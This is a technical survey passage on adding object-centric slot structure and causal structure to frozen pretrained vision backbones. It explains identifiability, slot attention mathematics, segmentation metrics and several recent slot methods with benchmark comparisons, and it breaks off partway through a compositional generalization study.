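# Adding object-centric and causal structure to pretrained foundation models

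## What built-in structure promised, and why it is now added to trained models

Object-centric learning and causal representation learning are branches of machine learning that aim to build models whose internal parts correspond to things in the world, with one part for each object in an image or one part for each quantity that causes something else. Researchers in both branches at first built these models from scratch, designing the structure into the architecture before training. More recently, many have started with a large pretrained network and added the structure to it.

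The large network is usually a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) uses that term for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples include GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and CLIP, which relates images to text. When someone adds structure to a foundation model, that model is called the backbone. The backbone is frozen if the new training doesn't change its weights. An image backbone typically divides a picture into small square patches and returns one vector of numbers per patch. A language model returns one vector per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. These vectors are called dense features. A 14 by 14 grid of patches gives 196 vectors, and nothing in the list marks where one object ends and the next begins.

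### Two balls and a spring

*Causal Discovery in Physical Systems from Videos* (Li, Torralba and colleagues, 2020) uses simulated videos of coloured balls moving in a plane, where invisible springs or rigid rods connect some of the pairs. In the smallest case, one spring connects a red ball and a blue ball. The video shows the balls' positions but not the spring's stiffness or its rest length (the length at which it neither pulls nor pushes), so a viewer has to infer both from the motion. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, includes a similar problem with a cylinder and a spring, where stiffness has to be inferred from visible quantities such as how far the spring compresses.

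A slot is a vector meant to describe one object. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) introduced the best-known module for producing slots. Its slots all share one format, and any slot can hold any object. A working slot model would turn a frame of the video into three vectors, for the red ball, the blue ball and the background, in no fixed order. The spring would get no slot because it isn't visible in the frame.

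A causal variable is a quantity in the process behind the data that can change on its own and whose change affects others. Here the positions, the velocities, the stiffness $k$ and the rest length $L$ all qualify. A structural causal model is a graph of such variables with a function for each one that computes its value from its parents in the graph and some noise. If the red ball sits at $x_1$, to the left of the blue ball at $x_2$, and both have mass $m$, then over a short time step $\Delta t$ the velocities follow

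$$v_1' := v_1 + \tfrac{\Delta t}{m}\,k\,(x_2 - x_1 - L) + \varepsilon_1, \qquad v_2' := v_2 - \tfrac{\Delta t}{m}\,k\,(x_2 - x_1 - L) + \varepsilon_2 .$$

The sign $:=$ means that the right side determines the left, not the reverse. Because each ball influences the other, the graph appears to contain a loop. Li and colleagues remove the loop by giving every variable a separate copy at each moment, so that arrows run only forward in time.

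An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. It deletes that variable's own equation and leaves all the others unchanged, according to the principle of independent mechanisms in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). Clamping the red ball to the table removes its velocity equation, but the spring still affects the blue ball as before. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Across many videos, a wide gap between two resting balls is good evidence of a long spring, but pulling the balls apart by hand does not change the spring's rest length. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) contrasts an ordinary statistical model, which specifies one probability distribution, with a causal model, which specifies one for every possible intervention.

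The 2020 video model shows what people hoped to gain from built-in structure. One module finds key points in the image, another infers which points interact and how, and a third uses the inferred graph to predict their motion. Because the model represents the connection between two balls explicitly, a user can replace it with another and predict what would have happened. In tests with five balls and with deforming fabrics, the model identified the interactions from short clips and extrapolated to graph sizes it hadn't been trained on. These were small simulated scenes, and the model's design already specified that they would be represented as points, edges and dynamics.

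### Identifiability

A model's parts may look right after one training run and be quite different after another, even if both runs predict equally well. Identifiability guarantees that, under stated assumptions, every best-fitting solution recovers the same underlying variables, up to harmless relabelling and rescaling. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the strict form. A model with parameters $\theta$ and data distribution $P_\theta$ is identifiable when $P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2}$ implies $\theta_1 = \theta_2$.

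Their example is a coin toss. If the parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses determine it. Suppose instead that a computer draws a Gaussian number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and prints "heads" whenever the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a deviation of 2 gives the same probability as a mean of 2 with a deviation of 4. No fitting method can recover $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately from the tosses, because the model itself makes such pairs indistinguishable.

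For learned representations strict equality asks too much. Nobody minds if a network stores the rest length in inches, or fourth in the list. The usual standard, in the notation of Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, allows for both. Let $Z_1^*, \dots, Z_D^*$ be the true variables and $Z_1, \dots, Z_D$ the learned numbers. Recovery is coordinatewise if

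$$Z_j = \psi_j\big(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, D,$$

where $\pi$ is a permutation and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function of a single variable. One learned number then carries the rest length and nothing else, perhaps on a warped scale. The weaker standard is blockwise. Split the coordinates into groups $B_1, \dots, B_K$ and ask only that

$$Z_{B_k} = \Psi_k\big(Z^*_{B_{\pi(k)}}\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

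with each $\Psi_k$ invertible. One group of learned numbers then holds everything about the red ball and nothing about the blue one, but position and velocity may be mixed together inside the group. Since a slot is a group of numbers, blockwise recovery is the natural thing to ask of slots.

The models in the same 2026 study captured most of the information about the true variables but did not keep each variable's information in one place. The study trained models on simulated robot videos from CausalVerse with 57 true variables and scored them on two measures. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, measures how well the learned numbers together predict the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient, MCC, measures how closely individual learned numbers correlate with individual true variables. Training by reconstruction gave an $R^2$ of 0.82 and an MCC of 0.25. The best of six training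 objectives, a contrastive one in which the model has to pick the correct future out of several candidates, reached 0.92 and 0.36. On simulated still images of a ball on a slope, with only seven variables, the best figures were 0.94 and 0.62. All these models already had a constraint designed to encourage causal structure.

### Why data alone do not settle it

Suppose someone places the two balls on a line before attaching the spring, choosing their positions $z_1$ (red) and $z_2$ (blue) independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The joint density is

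$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\Big),$$

which depends only on the distance of the point $(z_1, z_2)$ from the origin. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Then $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, and rotation preserves area, so $(u_1, u_2)$ has the same density as $(z_1, z_2)$. The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent, because they are jointly Gaussian and their covariance, half the variance of $z_2$ minus half the variance of $z_1$, is zero.

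Suppose model A stores $z_1$ and $z_2$ and draws the balls at those positions, while model B stores $u_1$ and $u_2$, rotates them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and then draws the balls. The two models produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no collection of photographs, however large, can distinguish them. But their variables represent different things. In model B, $u_1$ is the midpoint of the balls times $\sqrt 2$, and $u_2$ is the signed gap between them divided by $\sqrt 2$. A user who takes $u_1$ for the red ball's position and raises it by 1 will see both balls move by about 0.71.

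The same symmetry affects the arrows of a causal graph. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that for two standardized Gaussian variables, a linear model in which the first causes the second fits the data as well as one in which the second causes the first.

Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for unmixing signals, works on linear mixtures because non-Gaussian variables break the rotational symmetry. Neural networks are nonlinear, and there non-Gaussian variables are not enough. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives a construction that stretches each variable until it is Gaussian, rotates the variables together, and stretches them back, which mixes the variables but leaves their distribution unchanged. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) concludes from this that non-Gaussianity does not make the variables recoverable in the nonlinear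 case. Recovery requires something beyond a set of unordered images, such as time order, labels, interventions, or a restriction on how the variables combine into an image. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), for instance, uses such a restriction to prove coordinatewise recovery, provided that at most one variable is Gaussian.

### Inspectability

Identifiability concerns how a model relates to the world, while inspectability is the degree to which a person can read the model's internal parts, change them, and correctly predict the effect on its output. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a closely related property. It defines a function as interpretable to a user if running the function and translating its output into human terms gives the same result as translating the input first and having the user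 reason from it unaided. Interpretability therefore depends on the user and comes in degrees. Checking it case by case is infeasible even for tiny inputs, since an image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, about $10^{30}$.

Model B is inspectable but not identifiable. A user who is told that its two numbers are the midpoint and the gap can read them, change them and predict every resulting picture. But another training run could have produced model A, which fits equally well.

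For the opposite case, suppose a theorem guarantees that each of 57 learned numbers matches one true variable of a robot. The theorem does not determine which number represents the elbow, because the permutation $\pi$ is unknown, or what a value of 3 means, because the scale $\psi_j$ is unknown. If a large network then turns the 57 numbers into an action, a person may be unable to predict how changing any of them will affect that action. Labelled examples can supply the names and scales, but they do not make the network easier to understand.

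### From pixels to pretrained features

A more basic problem was that slot models trained from scratch did not find objects in photographs. In standard training, the model compressed an image into slots and reconstructed it from them, with a penalty for differences in the pixels. In *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, Yang and Yang (2023) trained more than 200 such models, using four methods published between 2016 and 2020. The images were 128 by 128 pixels, with about two to six objects each. The later methods segmented synthetic scenes of simple shapes well, but all four did badly on real objects, even after the researchers blanked out the background.

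The researchers then edited the real images step by step. They painted each object in its average colour, filled in its outline until it was convex, gave neighbouring objects clearly different textures, and evened out the objects' sizes. With all four edits in place, the models did as well as on the synthetic scenes. So the models had been picking out regions of uniform and distinctive colour, which coincide with objects in synthetic scenes but seldom do in real ones.

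*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) attributes the failure to the training target. A model can reduce pixel error quickly using colour statistics alone, so training puts little pressure on the slots to encode anything about objects. On MOVi-C, a simulated dataset of realistic scanned objects, a strengthened slot model trained on pixels scored 43.8 on a measure of how well it grouped the objects' pixels (100 is perfect), the same score as dividing every image into one fixed pattern of regular blocks.

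The paper's remedy, DINOSAUR, keeps the slots but trains them to reconstruct dense features from DINO, an image backbone pretrained without labels. These features vary little within an object. The score rose to between 67 and 69, and the method also found objects in everyday photographs. Two control experiments make the diagnosis fairly convincing. When the model took frozen DINO features as input but still had to reconstruct pixels, it produced striped masks and found no objects. When its encoder was trained from scratch but the target was DINO features, it did about as well as the version with a pretrained encoder, which suggests that the backbone helped mainly by providing a better reconstruction target.

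According to *FORLA* (2025), recent slot attention work on complex real images all builds on foundation models, with feature maps as the target. For image generation, *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) describes a choice between adapting powerful models that are biased towards text and building specialized models from scratch, often with less capacity. Akan adapts a pretrained image generator by adding small slot modules.

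### Where structure can go, and how to judge it

There are four places to attach structure to a trained network:

- After the encoder, a slot readout compresses the dense features into a few slots, so that 196 patch vectors become a red ball, a blue ball and a background.
- Before the answer, a concept bottleneck routes the prediction through named scores such as "spring stretched", although a score can leak information that its name does not cover.
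- Beside the frozen network, a causal adapter feeds the output of a causal graph into the backbone. Changing the rest length in the graph should then change the video that a frozen generator produces.
- In a second model, a structured student with an interpretable architecture learns to imitate the large one.

No identifiability guarantee automatically applies to any of these. An identifiability theorem covers only models that meet its assumptions, and the backbone was trained for a different goal, usually good prediction, which does not ensure identifiability. Li, Sun and colleagues give the example of a video of a moving person, where the position of one joint constrains another within the same frame. A network can accurately predict the next frame from a mixture of the two positions without representing either one separately.

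Any such hybrid therefore has to be tested in two ways. The first test is how much of the backbone's ability it keeps, which can be measured by comparing it with the backbone alone on the same task. The second is how much structure the attachment recovers, meaning whether its parts match true objects or variables, coordinatewise or blockwise, and whether changing a part has the effect a person would predict. Ability is much easier to measure on real data. Checking for a match requires knowing the true variables, and because such annotations are scarce outside simulators, the evidence on structure comes mostly from simulated scenes.

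## Grouping frozen image features into object slots

Many current slot readouts build on DINOSAUR, which trains slots to reconstruct a backbone's features instead of pixels (*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*). *SlotDiT* (Plepi and Behnke, 2026) uses this method with a frozen DINOv2 encoder as the first stage of a model that generates robot videos.

### From patches to slots and back

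The backbone is a vision transformer, a network that passes information between the patches of an image over about a dozen layers. DINOSAUR used one trained with DINO, and later versions often use DINOv2. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels split into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the frozen backbone returns $N = 196$ feature vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$.

Slot attention starts from $K$ random vectors $s_1, \dots, s_K$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread it learns in training. In each round it compares every patch with every slot. A learned linear map $k$ turns the patch into a key, another, $q$, turns the slot into a query, and the scaled dot product of the two is the score $M_{nj}$. A softmax across the slots converts the scores into shares:

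$$M_{nj} = \frac{k(h_n)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad A_{nj} = \frac{\exp(M_{nj})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(M_{nl})}.$$

Here $D$ is the length of the keys and queries. For each patch the shares add up to 1. A second normalization, this time over patches, turns each slot's shares into weights, and the slot receives the weighted average of the patches:

$$W_{nj} = \frac{A_{nj}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} A_{mj}}, \qquad u_j = \sum_{n=1}^{N} W_{nj}\, v(h_n), \qquad s_j \leftarrow \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{GRU}(s_j, u_j)\big).$$

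The map $v$ is also linear and learned. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a small network, sets how much of the old slot to keep, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network, refines the result. The next round scores the patches against the updated slots, and there are typically three rounds.

A decoder then has to rebuild all the patch features from the slots. Training minimizes the squared difference between its output $y$ and the backbone's features $h$:

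$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert y - h \rVert^2, \qquad y = \mathrm{Decoder}(s_1, \dots, s_K).$$

This loss trains only the slot module and the decoder. *Bridging the Gap* compares this training to distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Here the backbone is the teacher, and the student has to pass all its information through a few vectors.

### One round by hand

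Suppose there are three patches and two slots. Patch 1 lies on the red ball, patch 3 on the blue ball, and patch 2 straddles both. Slot 1's scores for the patches are 2, 1 and 0, and slot 2's are 0, 1 and 2. Slot 1's share of patch 1 is $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$. Its three shares add up to 1.5, so its weight on patch 1 is $0.88/1.5 \approx 0.59$.

| Patch | Score, slot 1 | Score, slot 2 | Share, slot 1 | Share, slot 2 | Weight, slot 1 | Weight, slot 2 |
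|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 2 (both) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 (blue) | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Ordinary cross-attention, which transformers use to pass information from one set of vectors to another, instead applies the softmax over patches, separately for each slot. Slot 1 would then get similar weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. But the two methods respond differently if slot 2's score for patch 1 rises from 0 to 4. In slot attention, slot 1's share of patch 1 falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and its weights become 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16. In ordinary cross-attention, slot 1's weights do not change, so both slots can take most of their content from the red ball while no slot describes the blue one.

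Competition divides the patches among the slots, and the reconstruction loss makes the division tend to follow objects. Seven slots have to reconstruct 196 features, and one vector can describe many patches well only if their features are alike. DINO features vary little within an object, so giving each object its own slot is an efficient way to lower the error. The slots also need to start from different random values, because two that started with the same values would receive the same shares and updates and stay identical through every round.

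The features already contain some of the grouping before a slot module processes them. When the DINOSAUR team ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, directly on DINO features from the simulated MOVi scenes, it separated objects better than a slot model trained on pixels. The method also doesn't depend on DINO specifically. The team tried targets from four ways of pretraining without labels. On everyday photographs, three of them scored between 40.4 and 40.9, and the fourth, which trains a network to fill in masked parts of an image, scored 37.7.

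### How to score a segmentation

These figures are values of the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), the measure behind the MOVi-C results in the previous section. To compute it, researchers assign each patch to the slot with the largest share, stretch the resulting grid of labels to the size of the image, and compare it with masks that people or a simulator supplied. The index looks at pairs of pixels. Let $T$ be the number of pairs that the true masks place in the same object, $P$ the number that the predicted masks place together, $S$ the number that both place together, and $M$ the number of all pairs. Then

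$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - TP/M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(T + P) - TP/M},$$

where $TP/M$ is the agreement to expect by chance. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, and papers usually multiply by 100. FG-ARI counts only pixels that belong to objects, while plain ARI includes the background.

The other common scores use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area they cover together. Mean best overlap (mBO) finds the highest IoU between each true mask and any predicted mask, then averages these values. Mean IoU (mIoU) is stricter because it pairs true and predicted masks one to one. Instance-level mBO uses a separate true mask for each object. Class-level mBO uses one true mask for all objects of the same category, so a slot that covers three sheep scores well at the class level.

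FG-ARI and mBO can rank the same two results in opposite order. Suppose an image contains two objects of ten patches each and one object of a single patch. Model A puts the tiny object into the same slot as a large one but gets everything else right, for an FG-ARI of 90 and an mBO of 67. Model B finds the tiny object but splits one of the large ones into equal halves, for an FG-ARI of 75 and an mBO of 83. Large objects contribute most of the pixel pairs used to compute FG-ARI, so missing a small object barely lowers it. The score is also unaffected by how far a mask spills into the background. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) leaves FG-ARI out of its main results because the metric favours dividing a scene into too few parts. The paper mentions that its method doubled FG-ARI on one simulated dataset, from 32 to 64.

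Four datasets recur below. PASCAL VOC photographs often show one large object, while COCO photographs show at least two objects and often dozens. MOVi-C and MOVi-E are simulated, with 3 to 10 objects per scene in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. The backbones are all small or base-size vision transformers.

### The decoder decides what counts as one object

DINOSAUR comes with two decoders. The simpler one treats every slot separately. It copies slot $j$ to each patch position, adds a code for the position, and runs the same small MLP everywhere. The MLP returns a predicted feature $\hat y_{nj}$ and a number $\alpha_{nj}$ for how strongly the slot is present at that patch. A softmax over slots turns the second output into a mask, and the final prediction is a weighted sum:

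$$y_n = \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_{nj}\,\hat y_{nj}, \qquad m_{nj} = \frac{\exp(\alpha_{nj})}{\sum_l \exp(\alpha_{nl})}.$$

This design is easy to inspect because deleting a slot removes its term and rescales the remaining masks without changing the features that the other slots predict.

The second decoder is an autoregressive transformer. It generates the features one patch at a time, and each prediction draws on all the slots and on the patches before it: $y_n = \mathrm{Decoder}(y_{<n}; s_1, \dots, s_K)$. This decoder is more powerful, and it cuts the reconstruction error roughly in half, as *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reports:

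| Dataset | Decoder | mBO, instances | mBO, classes | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | MLP | 35.0 | – | 0.24 |
| MOVi-C | Transformer | 42.4 | – | 0.14 |
| VOC | MLP | 39.5 | 40.9 | 0.33 |
| VOC | Transformer | 44.0 | 51.2 | 0.17 |
| COCO | MLP | 27.7 | 30.9 | 0.31 |
| COCO | Transformer | 31.6 | 39.7 | 0.16 |

The gains are largest at the class level, because the transformer tends to put related objects into one slot. The MLP decoder separates individual objects better. On MOVi-C, where the transformer used its spare slots to split objects, the MLP decoder scored 66.0 on FG-ARI and the transformer scored 55.7. So a lower reconstruction error doesn't mean that each slot matches a single object. The transformer also needs more tuning, and the paper recommends trying the MLP first on a new dataset.

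The choice of decoder matters more than most later refinements. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) compares two decoders in SPOT, a successor to DINOSAUR that uses the masks of one trained model to guide the training of a second. SPOT reached a class-level mBO of 44.3 on COCO with a transformer decoder and 32.4 with an MLP decoder. None of the label-free repairs described below matches this 11.9-point gain on COCO.

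Other methods use a diffusion model as the decoder, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, guided by the slots. These methods are usually meant for generating or editing images, and they do somewhat worse at finding objects. *HSA* (Madan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares one of them, SlotDiffusion, with DINOSAUR on COCO. SlotDiffusion had an FG-ARI of 29.0 against DINOSAUR's 37.0 and an mBO of 27.5 against 28.7, with about five times as many parameters. Akan gives such a decoder a register token, an extra vector that holds the background and overall style, so that the slots can specialize in objects.

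### Freezing or fine-tuning the encoder

DINOSAUR freezes its encoder because the alternatives failed. When the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained transformer together with the slot module, the slots no longer focused on objects, and when they started the transformer from random weights, training collapsed. They suspected that joint training might work with a very careful training setup.

If the encoder being fine-tuned also supplies the features that the slots must reconstruct, training can lower the error by making all patches alike, which destroys the information the slots need. A frozen copy of the original backbone avoids this by providing fixed targets. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues returned to fine-tuning in *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2025), which also examines how well a slot model works on datasets it wasn't trained on. Their model, FT-DINOSAUR,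 decodes with only the few most probable slots, which reduces redundancy among the slots.

Replacing the frozen backbone with a newer, stronger one has not reliably improved slots. Bock and colleagues reran DINOSAUR on VOC with DINOv2 features and got a class-level mBO of 49.5, compared with the published 51.2 for the original DINO. SPOT fell from 55.3 to 49.4. The patch sizes differed slightly, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the pretraining method.

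### Too many slots for the scene

The user has to choose the number of slots before training. DINOSAUR uses 6 for VOC, 7 for COCO, 11 for MOVi-C and 24 for MOVi-E, roughly in line with how crowded the scenes are. But a COCO photograph may contain two objects or thirty. With too many slots, the model splits a train into carriages or separates a face from its body, and with too few, it groups separate objects together.

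Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSlot*, let the number vary below a fixed maximum. Their method keeps a codebook of 512 prototypes, which are typical slot vectors collected over the whole dataset. It works in two passes:

1. Ordinary slot attention produces a provisional set of slots.
2. The method replaces each provisional slot with its nearest prototype. If several slots choose the same prototype, it keeps one and drops the others.
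3. The remaining prototypes become the starting slots for a second pass of slot attention, with noise on the features that shrinks to zero over the rounds.
4. The final slots nudge their prototypes towards themselves, so the codebook follows the data.

On COCO, with a DINOv2 backbone and a maximum of seven slots, MetaSlot raised mBO from 27.7 to 29.5 and FG-ARI from 38.6 to 40.3 compared with ordinary slot attention. Without the step that drops duplicates, mBO was 28.5, so that step accounts for more than half of the mBO gain. The prototypes were also somewhat interpretable, since one consistently attracted keyboards and another umbrellas, which random starting vectors cannot do.

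That same consistency suggests a weakness. If every umbrella maps to one prototype, two umbrellas in a photograph look like duplicates, and the method drops one before the second pass. The COCO averages show that removing redundant slots helps more than it hurts there, but they don't show how often MetaSlot loses a real object. On simulated scenes of textured shapes, however, adding MetaSlot to SlotDiffusion lowered FG-ARI from 82.7 to 77.6.

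### One object in several slots

Slot merging, the method of Chatzisavvas and colleagues, detects redundancy by where the slots look instead of what they contain. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of two slots over all patches, and let $C$ be the amount they have in common. Their overlap is a soft version of IoU:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{C}{\sum_n p_n + \sum_n q_n - C}, \qquad C = \sum_n p_n q_n.$$

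In the worked example above, $p = (0.88, 0.50, 0.12)$ and $q = (0.12, 0.50, 0.88)$. The numerator is 0.46 and the denominator is 2.54, so the overlap is 0.18. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the two slots with their average, weighted by each slot's total share, and adds their attention maps. It then recomputes the overlaps and repeats until no pair exceeds the threshold. The threshold comes from the distribution of overlaps on each dataset, and merging begins only after the slots have settled during training.

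Adding slot merging to DINOSAUR with a base-size DINO backbone raised class-level mBO from 51.2 to 55.3 on VOC and from 38.8 to 42.8 on COCO. Instance-level mBO on MOVi-C rose from 42.4 to 48.4. The baselines are published figures for models with one slot fewer, so the comparisons aren't perfectly matched. A control on VOC makes the result more convincing, because switching redundant slots off instead of merging them gave a class-level mBO of 51.2, no better than the baseline. The discarded slots evidently held information about the object that the surviving slot lacked.

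Merging can also help an already trained model. Using it in DINOSAUR only at test time gave 52.7 on VOC, a little over a third of the full gain. In SlotDiffusion, it raised mIoU from 57.2 to 64.5 without further training, although instance-level mBO fell from 61.5 to 60.5. It also made editing more predictable. Deleting a slot removes the whole object only if no other slot holds part of it, and without merging, parts of the object often remained.

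Merging improved the masks, but the slots still stored positions imprecisely. The researchers froze the merged model and trained small heads on VOC to predict each object's class and centre from its slot. The heads predicted the class correctly 77.0% of the time, up from 74.3% without merging. For the centre, $R^2$ was about 0.26, up from about 0.24, so the heads recovered only about a quarter of the variation in position.

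### Several objects in one slot

Transformer decoders often make the opposite error, placing all the people in a photograph in one slot. Merging slots can't undo this. DINOSAUR uses only the backbone's final layer, so Bock and colleagues looked for extra information in the rest of the backbone. In one of their pictures, slots computed from layer 10 combined a person and a dog, while slots from the last two layers separated them but included bits of background.

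Their method, MUFASA, runs a separate slot attention module on each of the last four layers. Slots have no fixed order, so slot 3 in one layer may correspond to slot 5 in the next. The method therefore matches slots across layers by how much their masks overlap. A small network then fuses the matching slots into one set, and a single decoder rebuilds the features of the last layer. Most of the improvement depends on the learned fusion. On VOC, plain SPOT reaches a class-level mBO of 55.3 and SPOT with MUFASA reaches 59.8, but averaging the matching slots instead of using the fusion network gives only 55.6.

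Adding MUFASA to DINOSAUR increased class-level mBO from 51.2 to 57.6 on VOC and from 39.7 to 43.0 on COCO, and instance-level mBO on MOVi-C from 42.4 to 49.2. These scores are slightly higher than those from slot merging on the same type of backbone. MUFASA adds about 21% more trainable parameters and lowers the speed from 271 to 217 images per second, but the model learns much faster. On VOC, it passed the best result of DINOSAUR alone after 2.1 hours of training, while DINOSAUR took 21.5 hours to reach that result.

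MUFASA does little to stop several people from sharing a slot. It raised DINOSAUR's instance-level mBO on COCO by only 1.1 points, a third of the class-level gain. For the stronger SPOT model, instance-level mBO rose from 34.7 to 34.8, while FG-ARI fell from 37.8 to 35.6. Bock and colleagues acknowledge that objects of the same class still tend to end up in the same slot. MUFASA mostly improves the boundaries around categories, and separating individuals in crowded photographs remains difficult.

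### Parts, wholes and categories

Sometimes there is no single correct grouping. A skier with poles could be one object or three, and reconstruction alone doesn't favor either. In practice, the number of slots and the decoder determine which grouping results. Madan and colleagues argue that people have to supply some of the information, because categories such as "vehicle" are human conventions that can't be inferred from how two cars look.

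Hierarchical slot attention (HSA) groups each image in three ways at once, using the same frozen DINOv2 features. On COCO, a module with 2 slots separates foreground from background, one with 6 slots finds categories, and one with 11 slots finds individual objects. For 10% of the training images, an additional loss compares the slots' attention maps with human-drawn masks. An alignment loss, which needs no labels, encourages each fine slot to resemble one of the coarser slots.

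HSA scored an ARI of 69.0, 55.2 and 47.1 at the three levels on COCO. SPOT, trained separately for each number of slots and without labels, scored 27.5, 40.6 and 36.7. An ablation shows where the improvement came from:

| Training signals | Foreground/background | Categories | Individual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 46.3 | 39.0 | 35.2 |
| Reconstruction and alignment | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.6 |
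| Reconstruction and labels | 66.9 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| All three | 67.0 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

Nearly all of HSA's improvement comes from the labels, and the alignment loss adds almost nothing. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of a few masks than for the value of hierarchy. Even with 1% of the labels, HSA beat every label-free baseline at all three levels. But the benefit depends on how a model uses the labels. When SPOT received the same 10%, its score for individual objects fell from 36.7 to 36.3.

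The nesting is also imperfect. Madan and colleagues found that, on average, 82.7% of an HSA category slot's attention fell inside the best-matching foreground or background slot, compared with 88.6% to 92.5% for models trained separately at each level. HSA was better at putting slots of the same true category under the same coarser slot, scoring 92.8% compared with 87.5% for the best of the other models. Its finest level is the individual object, so it has no level for parts of objects, such as a car's wheels.

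### Keeping the same slot on the same object

In a video, a slot also has to stay with its object from frame to frame. If slot attention starts from new random vectors for every frame, a red ball may be in slot 1 in one frame and slot 3 in the next. Any model learning how the ball moves then first has to work out which slot to follow.

Video versions of this method start each frame with the previous frame's slots. The first stage of Plepi and Behnke's model computes $S_t = \mathrm{GRU}(U_t, S_{t-1})$, where $S_{t-1}$ holds the previous frame's slots and $U_t$ holds the weighted averages of the new frame's patches. A small transformer models the change between frames. Because the slots carry over, the one that held a red ball starts close to the ball's features and usually scores highest for the ball's patches again. This can fail when two similar balls cross, or when the ball goes behind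 something and other patches fill its slot.

VideoSAUR, which adapts DINOSAUR to video, is a common baseline for such models. Liu and colleagues replaced its slot module with MetaSlot and tested both versions on short YouTube clips. FG-ARI rose from 49.0 to 67.3 and mBO from 30.8 to 33.7. The much larger gain in FG-ARI calls for caution because MetaSlot removes slots and FG-ARI tends to reward coarser groupings. The experiment shows better video segmentation but is only indirect evidence of better tracking, because neither score measures identity switches separately.

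Akan addresses identity more directly with invariant slot attention, which stores an object's pose separately from its appearance. The appearance part of the slot can then stay constant while the object moves, and a transformer combines the slots over time to keep them consistent.

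## What slots keep and lose of the pretrained model's ability

Segmentation scores measure how well slots divide up an image, but not how much of the backbone's information the slots keep. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the small version of DINOv2 returns 256 vectors of 384 numbers, or 98,304 numbers in total. A readout with 7 slots of 256 numbers reduces these to 1,792, about 55 times fewer. To measure the loss, researchers train the same question-answering network once on the backbone's dense features and once on the slots, then compare the accuracy of the two versions.

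*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) used this method to test compositional generalization, the ability to perform correctly on new combinations of properties that each appeared in training. For example, a model trained only on red cubes and blue spheres should also be able to answer questions about a blue cube. Researchers have long expected slots to help with this because they keep objects separate.

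### Three simulated worlds

The test needs full control over which objects appear in training, so all the images are simulated. CLEVRTex combines 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials into 192 possible objects. Super-CLEVR has 21 kinds of vehicle that vary in size, material, colour and texture, giving 2,688 possible objects. MOVi-C has 36 kinds of household object in 3 sizes, giving 108 possible objects. Each image shows three to six objects.

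The researchers reserved 20% of the possible objects for testing. They then built easy, medium and hard training sets for each world, using 80%, 40% and 20% of the objects. Super-CLEVR was too easy at these proportions, so they used 10%, 5% and 1% there. Each training set has 40,000 images, but the hard sets contain far fewer kinds of object than the easy ones. The hard CLEVRTex set uses about 38 of the 192 possible objects.

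Each image comes with about 42 automatically generated questions, such as how many objects share a given property. A pretrained language model, T5, turns each question into vectors. A small transformer takes these and the image vectors and picks an answer from a fixed list of 28 to 106 options. Kapl and colleagues trained a two-layer and a five-layer version of this transformer.

The researchers compared two backbones with their slot versions. DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR with DINOv2 features. SigLIPSAUR2, which they built themselves, instead uses features from SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images paired with text. It compresses even more than DINOSAURv2, from 196 vectors of 768 numbers to 7 of 256, or 84 times fewer numbers. For a lower baseline, a transformer received only the question and could rely only on the statistics of the answers. For an upper baseline, another transformer received the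 true properties of every object in place of an image.

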